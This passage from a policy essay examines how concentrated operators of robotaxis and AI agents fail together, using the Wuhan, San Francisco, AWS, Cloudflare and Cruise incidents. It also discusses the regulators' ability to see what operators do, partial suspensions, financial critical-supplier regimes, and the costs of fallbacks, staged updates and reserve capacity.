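Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. One of them, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of a ring road. Lu told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that customer service didn't answer and that after half an hour a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue". The doors would open, but Lu didn't want to step out into fast traffic. Police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show that other drivers had rear-ended some of the cars.

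Whether passengers got help quickly depended largely on luck. Another passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone picked up, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that a third pressed the emergency button, reached a person within seconds and walked away from the car.

The police attributed the outage to a system failure, but nobody has published a fuller explanation. In April, a Wuhan transport official promised that the findings would be made public. FintecDaily reported that by early September Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. A commentary on 凤凰网科技, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact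 that the cars lost contact but gives no source.

If Zhu is right, the cars could still see the road and steer when they stopped, but their safe fallback failed. Zhu thought they should have pulled over to the roadside. If they had been able to do this without a connection, the same fault would have been only an inconvenience. The cause hasn't been published, so other companies can't check whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

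The outage then affected companies that had nothing to do with it. *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Star, 2026), a late April Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, described a nationwide suspension of new permits for driverless cars that prevented companies from enlarging their fleets, starting new tests or entering new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

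Two of Baidu's rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, said their existing services were running normally. So having several operators protected passengers in other cities from Baidu's fault, but the government's freeze on permits still affected the rivals. It was at least the second such freeze, as regulators had also stopped approving permits for several months in late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work.

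Regulators finished an industry-wide safety review in late June, and permits then began to return gradually in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Apollo Go resumed service in three outlying districts of Wuhan at the start of August, four months after it stopped. FintecDaily reported that people in one of those districts still waited a long time without getting a car.

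A chokepoint therefore carries some of the risk of a single point of failure even when nothing is broken. Like California's freeway order, the suspension in Wuhan took all the operator's cars there out of use at once, including any that would have been safe.

### Outages at cloud and AI companies

Software agents depend on shared systems even more than robotaxis do, because most of them use a model that runs in a company's data centre. The largest recent failure of such a system began late on October 19, 2025, in Amazon's group of data centres in Northern Virginia, and lasted about 15 hours. According to Amazon, two automated processes that maintain the internet address of a database service interfered with each other and left the service without an address. Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, counted more than 17 million problem reports about more than 3,500 companies. Perplexity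 was among the companies that went down.

Amazon repaired the database in under three hours. Clearing a queue much like the one in San Francisco took most of the remaining time. The system that starts new virtual machines had lost contact with the servers it manages, and it had so many to reconnect that its attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue. It recovered only after engineers held back new work. Machines that customers had started before the outage kept running, so an agent already working on one of them would have been unaffected if it needed nothing else from Amazon.

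AI companies have also had failures. On June 10, 2025, a routine update to the operating system on OpenAI's servers disconnected many of its chips from the network. For more than ten hours, ChatGPT and the API were slow or returned errors for users around the world, though some requests still got through.

A customer can prepare for an outage by arranging to use a second provider, which works if the two providers don't share a weak point. On November 18, 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, blocked access to ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. Cloudflare took about three hours to restore most traffic.

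It also works only if the second provider has spare capacity, and high utilization leaves little. In the pooling example, an operator with 10,000 users kept its machines busy 88 percent of the time. Suppose three providers of equal size all run at that level and one of them fails. The other two each have 12 percent of their capacity free, together enough for about 27 percent of the failed provider's work. The rest of its customers have to wait, or everyone's agents slow down.

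A halted software agent usually does less harm than a halted car, because it doesn't block a street. The exceptions are agents that stop halfway through a task, such as one that has cancelled a patient's old appointment but hasn't booked the new one.

### Different models, same mistakes

Agents can also fail together when no system is down. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

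Models from the same company, or with the same design, tended to make more similar mistakes. But the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. A bank that buys agents from three developers to check one another therefore gets less protection than it may expect. Suppose the first model makes ten mistakes in a hundred decisions, and a second model reviews them. The second model misses one mistake if it gets a tenth of those ten cases wrong, but five if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first and gets half of them wrong.

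The 60 percent figure has limitations. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so people who get an exam question wrong probably also agree more often than chance would predict. The figure also doesn't show how often two models get the same question wrong. And a multiple-choice test is very different from an agent's work, in which an early mistake can be corrected later or can spoil everything that follows.

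Breaking up the operators would do little about this, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake no matter who runs them.

### Stolen access

An intruder at a central provider may gain access to all its customers. In August 2025, attackers stole digital keys from Salesloft, a company whose AI chat agent, Drift, talks to visitors on its customers' websites. Customers had given Drift access to their sales records, so the attackers could use the keys to read those records without breaking into the customers' systems. The theft affected several security companies, and Google's security researchers estimated that it affected more than 700 organisations in total.

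A chatbot that only answers questions has little worth stealing apart from its conversations, but an agent that pays bills or edits files needs standing permission to do so. A company that sells agents to a thousand firms may hold the permissions for all of them in one place.

However, dispersed systems can be even easier to attack. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email software, on servers that organisations ran for themselves. The journalist Brian Krebs reported at least 30,000 victims in the United States. Microsoft's cloud email service was not vulnerable to those flaws. The owners of the separate servers all had the same software, and each had to install the fix. Thousands of people running personal agents on home computers would be in much the same position.

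### Whether large operators fail less often

Defenders of large operators can reply that one very reliable provider is better than ten careless ones. A big company can afford engineers on duty all night, spare equipment and regular drills. In its filing, Waymo mentions a team of incident managers who work around the clock and can call on more than 100 specialists, support that few individuals could arrange for one car.

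How much more reliable a shared provider has to be than separate ones depends on how the harm grows with the number of services stopped. If ten stopped services do ten times the harm of one, the shared provider is better if it fails even slightly less often than the separate ones. If the harm instead grows with the square of the number stopped, ten at once do 100 times the harm of one. Counting the harm of one stopped service as 1, ten separate services that each fail on 1 percent of days cause an expected daily harm of 0.109, while a shared provider that fails on a share q of days causes 100q. The two are equal when q is about 0.11 percent, so the shared provider has to fail only about one-ninth as often as each separate service.

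A large operator could plausibly manage that for everyday faults. Rare emergencies are harder because nobody, including the operator, has much experience of them. Waymo's larger fleet meant that more cars could get stuck at once in the blackout, and its confirmation rule dated from its early days, when the fleet was small. Waymo admitted that it needed to adapt the rule to its current size.

Recovery times vary too much to support a general claim. Waymo's service was mostly back within a day, and Amazon's within 15 hours. Baidu's Apollo Go took four months to return to part of Wuhan, but the authorities were investigating during that time, so the delay doesn't show how long Baidu needed for repairs.

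There is some evidence that operators learn. When a storm flooded San Francisco's streets on November 18, 2026, Waymo had tracked it in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 AM, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). The queue example favours this kind of early withdrawal. Even so, several cars got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

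Other incidents suggest that the learning is slow or narrow. The city's filing describes an emergency on June 8, 2025, six months before the blackout, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting effective help. The mayor had to text the company that day too. On July 4, 2026, with the blackout repairs in place, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*).

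## What decides whether a concentrated operator can be overseen safely

Waymo controlled all of its cars both when California ordered them off the freeways and when they blocked intersections during the San Francisco blackout. The order was easy to carry out and the blackout was not, so control by a single company can't explain the difference. Four questions explain more of it:

- Can the regulator see what the agents are doing?
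- Can it restrict one function without stopping everything?
- Does a halt leave the agents in a safe fallback?
- Do users have a substitute in the meantime?

No law or study groups these four conditions together, but a regulator could test each of them before an emergency.

### What the regulator can see

On January 9, 2026, nearly three weeks after the blackout, California Public Utilities Commission officials asked Waymo how many cars had stalled and when. Waymo's representative, Jack Stoddard, declined to answer, citing "trade secret" concerns, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Cindy Reyes, who works for a union that represents ride-hailing drivers, challenged that claim and called for investigations of Waymo to be public.

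Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed the 1,593 long stops after all. It said in a footnote that the disclosure was voluntary and that it still claimed confidentiality for the same kind of data in its quarterly reports and elsewhere. The commission had also asked how long the stops lasted and whether the cars had passengers. Waymo answered neither question, though it explained in general terms how passengers can leave a stopped car.

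Waymo has some reason to be cautious. Its count includes ordinary delays that a reader could mistake for failures, and detailed figures might show a rival where Waymo's software performs poorly. The commission still receives the data each quarter, but because it is confidential, the firefighters and 911 dispatchers who have to deal with stopped cars can't see it, and outside researchers can't check it.

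Cruise, a robotaxi company then controlled by General Motors, was a more serious case. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. In its suspension order, the California DMV said the video Cruise showed it on October 3 ended at the first stop, and that Cruise did not mention the later movement. The department learned of that movement from another government agency and obtained the full video on October 13. On October 24, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, finding that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

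Cruise said it had shown the department the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators but had connection problems, and that they didn't point out the dragging. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators more than any plan to deceive. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

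A good test of whether a regulator can see what an operator's agents do is whether it would notice an omission from the operator's reports. The DMV noticed one only because another agency knew more than it did. After the blackout, San Francisco could check Waymo's account against its own records, which showed that emergency workers had moved at least twice as many cars as Waymo reported. For software agents, the equivalent records would come from the banks and websites they deal with.

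Concentration makes such checks more important, since a single company may hold nearly all the evidence about its agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules based on disclosure by providers work poorly where several companies share responsibility for an agent. They add that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to oversee agents.

### Why dependence makes a full suspension harder

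In August 2023, after several crashes, including one with a fire truck, the DMV took a milder step than the October suspension by asking Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The suspension itself still let Cruise test cars with a safety driver. Waymo's freeway order was narrower still, because its cars could keep carrying passengers on other roads.

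A regulator can restrict one function only if the operator can switch it off separately. Waymo's cars, for example, could already plan routes that avoided freeways. A software agent that reads and pays invoices would similarly need separate permissions for reading and paying. If one password covers both, the operator can stop the payments only by shutting down the whole agent.

Partial measures matter most when many people depend on an operator. Suppose the other services in a city can absorb 20 percent of all trips. If a regulator suspends an operator that provides 10 percent of trips, every passenger can find another ride. If the operator provides 50 percent, 30 percent of the city's trips don't happen. The regulator has to weigh this certain loss against the uncertain harm of letting the operator continue, and the operator knows it. The threat of suspension is therefore least believable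 when the operator is largest, as with a bank that is too big to fail.

There is no sign that the DMV hesitated for this reason in November 2026, but it didn't have to stop Waymo's whole service. Cruise was easier to suspend because it had a few hundred cars and its passengers could switch to Waymo or a human driver.

The disruption a suspension causes also depends on how easily it can be lifted. In its January filing, Waymo asked the CPUC to let the agency's staff restore most suspended permits without a vote by the commissioners, once the DMV had restored its own permit. A regulator might suspend a company more readily if it could reverse the decision quickly. But a vote gives outsiders a chance to question whether the company has solved the problem.

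Substitutes can fail along with the operator. During the blackout, the Bay Area's BART trains and San Francisco's light rail also had to cut service, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Counting the alternatives on an ordinary day would have overstated what was available in the blackout.

### How finance handles shared suppliers

Financial regulators have faced a similar problem since banks began moving their systems to a few cloud companies. Walker (2026) reported in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The act has applied since January 2025.

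DORA starts by identifying which suppliers financial firms depend on. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how three European authorities collected registers of financial firms' technology contracts, then assessed how important each supplier was and how easily its customers could replace it. No comparable register exists for AI agents in general, so a regulator would have to ask hospitals to find out how many would lose their agents if one model provider failed.

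The European authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical in November 2025. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data-centre operators, network companies and sellers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). Each has a lead overseer that can demand information, inspect the supplier and make recommendations. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the European authorities' supervisory staff at about 30, or fewer than two for each supplier. National authorities also contribute to the examination teams.

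Under the act, a supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection can face daily fines of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover. Ignoring a recommendation doesn't itself lead to such a fine. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the supplier. That order is hard to use against a supplier that needs oversight because so many firms depend on it. If hundreds of banks had to leave Amazon's cloud at once, the order could cause the disruption that DORA is supposed to prevent.

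Under Britain's newer regime for critical third parties, the Treasury designated the European or British subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. On November 17, it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and the payments company Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Regulators can require these companies to test how their services would cope with severe disruption, assess their own compliance, submit to expert reviews and report incidents in stages, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon, has suggested a similar approach for robotaxis, in which Waymo would rehearse disasters at its test sites and invite city officials to take part.

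Someone also has to pay for this oversight. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reported that British regulators were taking comments until January 19, 2027, on how to recover the cost.

Neither regime covers a specialist AI developer. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By early December, the government had designated large cloud companies but not Anthropic or OpenAI. European officials said on December 2 that specialist AI developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future, but they gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). DORA lets suppliers apply voluntarily,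 and one of the officials, Marc Andries, said AI companies were interested in joining.

A bank that runs Claude on Amazon's servers therefore has a hosting company under financial oversight and a model provider outside it. Bringing Anthropic under the British regime would solve only part of the problem. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that the regime covers the resilience of services to financial firms and is not a general approval of the supplier. A model could meet every uptime target while agents that use it pay the wrong invoices, and the bank would still be responsible for those payments.

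Financial firms are also under pressure to arrange substitutes for their cloud providers. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reported that regulators and risk officers see dependence on a few technology companies as an obstacle to resilience. Form3 runs its payment services on several clouds at once, so a regulator could in principle restrict one cloud without stopping Form3's payments.

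A second supplier is a poor backup if the same decision can cut off both. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that in July 2026 a committee of British MPs pointed to US restrictions on Anthropic's latest models and later limits on access to OpenAI's. A British bank that keeps a second American model in reserve is protected from a fault at either company, but not from a US rule that applies to both.

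### Fallbacks and staged updates

Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian while pulling over, a fallback that is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane but not when someone is under the car. An agent therefore needs to know enough about its surroundings to choose a fallback without waiting for a distant person or computer.

Since the blackout, Waymo has made its cars less dependent on individual answers from staff. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information, so they request fewer confirmations. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals spike. Finding somewhere for the cars to park may be a harder problem. Waymo started returning cars to the depot at about 3 PM that day because its own facilities were losing power, so the blackout affected some of the places where the cars could have parked.

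Letting cars decide locally barely reduces utilization, because no car has to stand idle waiting for help. However, the operator has to do more engineering and testing, and accept more risk. If a car crosses a dark intersection without asking for help, nobody will catch any mistake it makes.

Software agents can usually save their work and wait out an outage. An agent rescheduling a patient's appointment should book the new one before cancelling the old one, or at least be able to restore the old one. To keep working through an outage, an agent would need a local model. A $2,000 gaming card bought for this purpose and used for 15 hours of outages a year over four years would cost about $33 per useful hour, more than the $20-an-hour worker.

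Staged updates deal with faults that the operator itself introduces. The operator installs new software on a small part of the fleet, waits for problems and then updates the rest. Suppose a new version makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 trips. If 1 percent of a fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week runs it for two weeks, the operator should expect one mistake but has a 37 percent chance of seeing none. If 10 percent of the fleet runs it for the same period, the operator should expect ten mistakes and is almost certain to see at least one, but more passengers are exposed.

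This barely reduces utilization, because the other cars keep driving on the old version. But the old version may be the dangerous one. A slower release of Waymo's June update, for example, would have left the construction-zone fault in place longer. An operator can release an update slowly without that risk if it restricts the affected function until the update is complete, which in this example would mean giving up freeway trips for a few weeks. Data centres also need some spare machines, because a server usually can't do useful work while it restarts. Updating 5 percent of the servers at a time removes up to 5 percent of capacity.

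A staged release can't reveal a fault that appears only in rare conditions. For example, two weeks without incident in Phoenix wouldn't show what happens when a third of San Francisco loses power.

### Spare supervisors

In the queue example, the 800 cars would make 4,800 requests an hour if they all kept moving, and the staff can answer 600. If it takes 70 people to answer those 600, answering every request promptly would take about 560. Employing the additional 490 around the clock at $25 an hour would cost about $107 million a year. They would have almost nothing to do except in an emergency, so the staff's utilization would fall to about an eighth of its usual level.

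For rare emergencies, parking 700 cars for six hours would be far cheaper than keeping extra supervisors in reserve. The operator would lose $84,000 in fares if each car would otherwise have completed one $20 ride an hour. Passengers would still need another way home, so the plan has to include other transport.

Some spare staff would still help with ordinary surges, and they could do other work until needed. Customer-service employees trained in remote assistance would cost much less than dedicated standby staff.

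### How isolation and backup use up the operator's advantage

An operator can also limit a failure by dividing its system into regions that don't depend on each other. In the pooling example, splitting the 10,000 users into ten separate pools raises the number of machines needed from 565 to about 707 and lowers utilization from 88 to 71 percent, but a fault confined to one pool interrupts service for only a tenth of the users.

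Robotaxi companies already have part of this protection, since a car in Phoenix can't serve a passenger in San Francisco. Isolating their support staff would cost more. The pool of 1,000 agents in the earlier example needed 34 supervisors, but ten groups of 100 would need seven each, or 70 in total. That would raise the cost of supervision from 85 cents to $1.75 per agent-hour, and staff in one region could no longer help with a local emergency in another.

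Model providers can also back one another up. Suppose n providers of equal size want the others to be able to take over when one fails. If each could normally run at utilization u, it now has to limit itself to:

u(n − 1)/n

With u at 88 percent, ten providers would each run at about 80 percent, three at 59 percent and two at 44 percent. Concentration therefore makes backup more expensive, because each remaining provider has to take a larger share of the failed one's work. If there is only one provider, no other can take over its work.

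The customer also has to connect the agent to a second model and test it there. A company that waits until an outage to try its second model may find, as the Stanford group did with OpenClaw, that its prompts and settings suit only the original model.

The table applies these measures to the hypothetical machine from the earlier examples.

| Arrangement | Utilization | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|---|
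| One pool of 10,000 users, no reserve | 88% | $5.90 |
| Ten isolated regions | 71% | $6.80 |
| One pool, with room to cover for one of three providers | 59% | $7.80 |
| Isolated regions and room for backup | 47% | $9.30 |
| Independent pool of 100 users, no reserve | 43% | $9.90 |

A large operator that adopts both measures pays almost as much per hour as a pool of 100 users with no reserve. Safe operation requires it to give up some of the high utilization that let it deploy early. If the machine's yearly cost halves every year, agents become worth deploying about 11 months later than they would without the reserves. The operator still reaches that point more than three years before someone who owns a machine and uses it 5 percent of the time, but without the reserves its lead would have been four years.

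Renters share the cost. With a 25 percent markup, the cost of an hour rises from about $7.40 to $11.60, still well below the $20 wage.

An operator can use its reserve capacity for research, as DeepSeek does at night, or sell it at a discount as interruptible capacity. In an emergency, the customers who bought the discounted capacity lose their agents first, so selling it works best if those agents are doing work that can wait. A robotaxi company has fewer ways to use its reserve.

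Operators probably won't keep enough in reserve voluntarily. One that keeps none spends over a third less than one with both protections, and when its cars delay an ambulance, some of the harm falls on other people. A careful operator could lose customers to a careless one for years before an emergency showed the difference. A regulator that wants reserves would have to require them of every competing operator and test that they work.

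### Three incidents compared

The freeway order meets the conditions best. Too little information is public to judge the Wuhan outage on every condition.

| Condition | Freeway order, November 2026 | San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Wuhan outage, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator can see | Partly; it knew of the incidents, but the rate per freeway mile is unknown | Partly; stop counts came six weeks later, and the length of the stops is unknown | Unknown; officials have not published their findings |
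| One function can be restricted | Yes | Untested; Waymo suspended the whole service | Unknown during the outage; service later returned district by district |
| Halt leaves a safe fallback | Yes; cars used other roads | No for cars that blocked intersections | No for cars that stopped in traffic lanes |
| Users have a substitute | Yes; slower routes in the same cars | Partly; rail service was also reduced | No for passengers stuck on the ring road; unknown for others |
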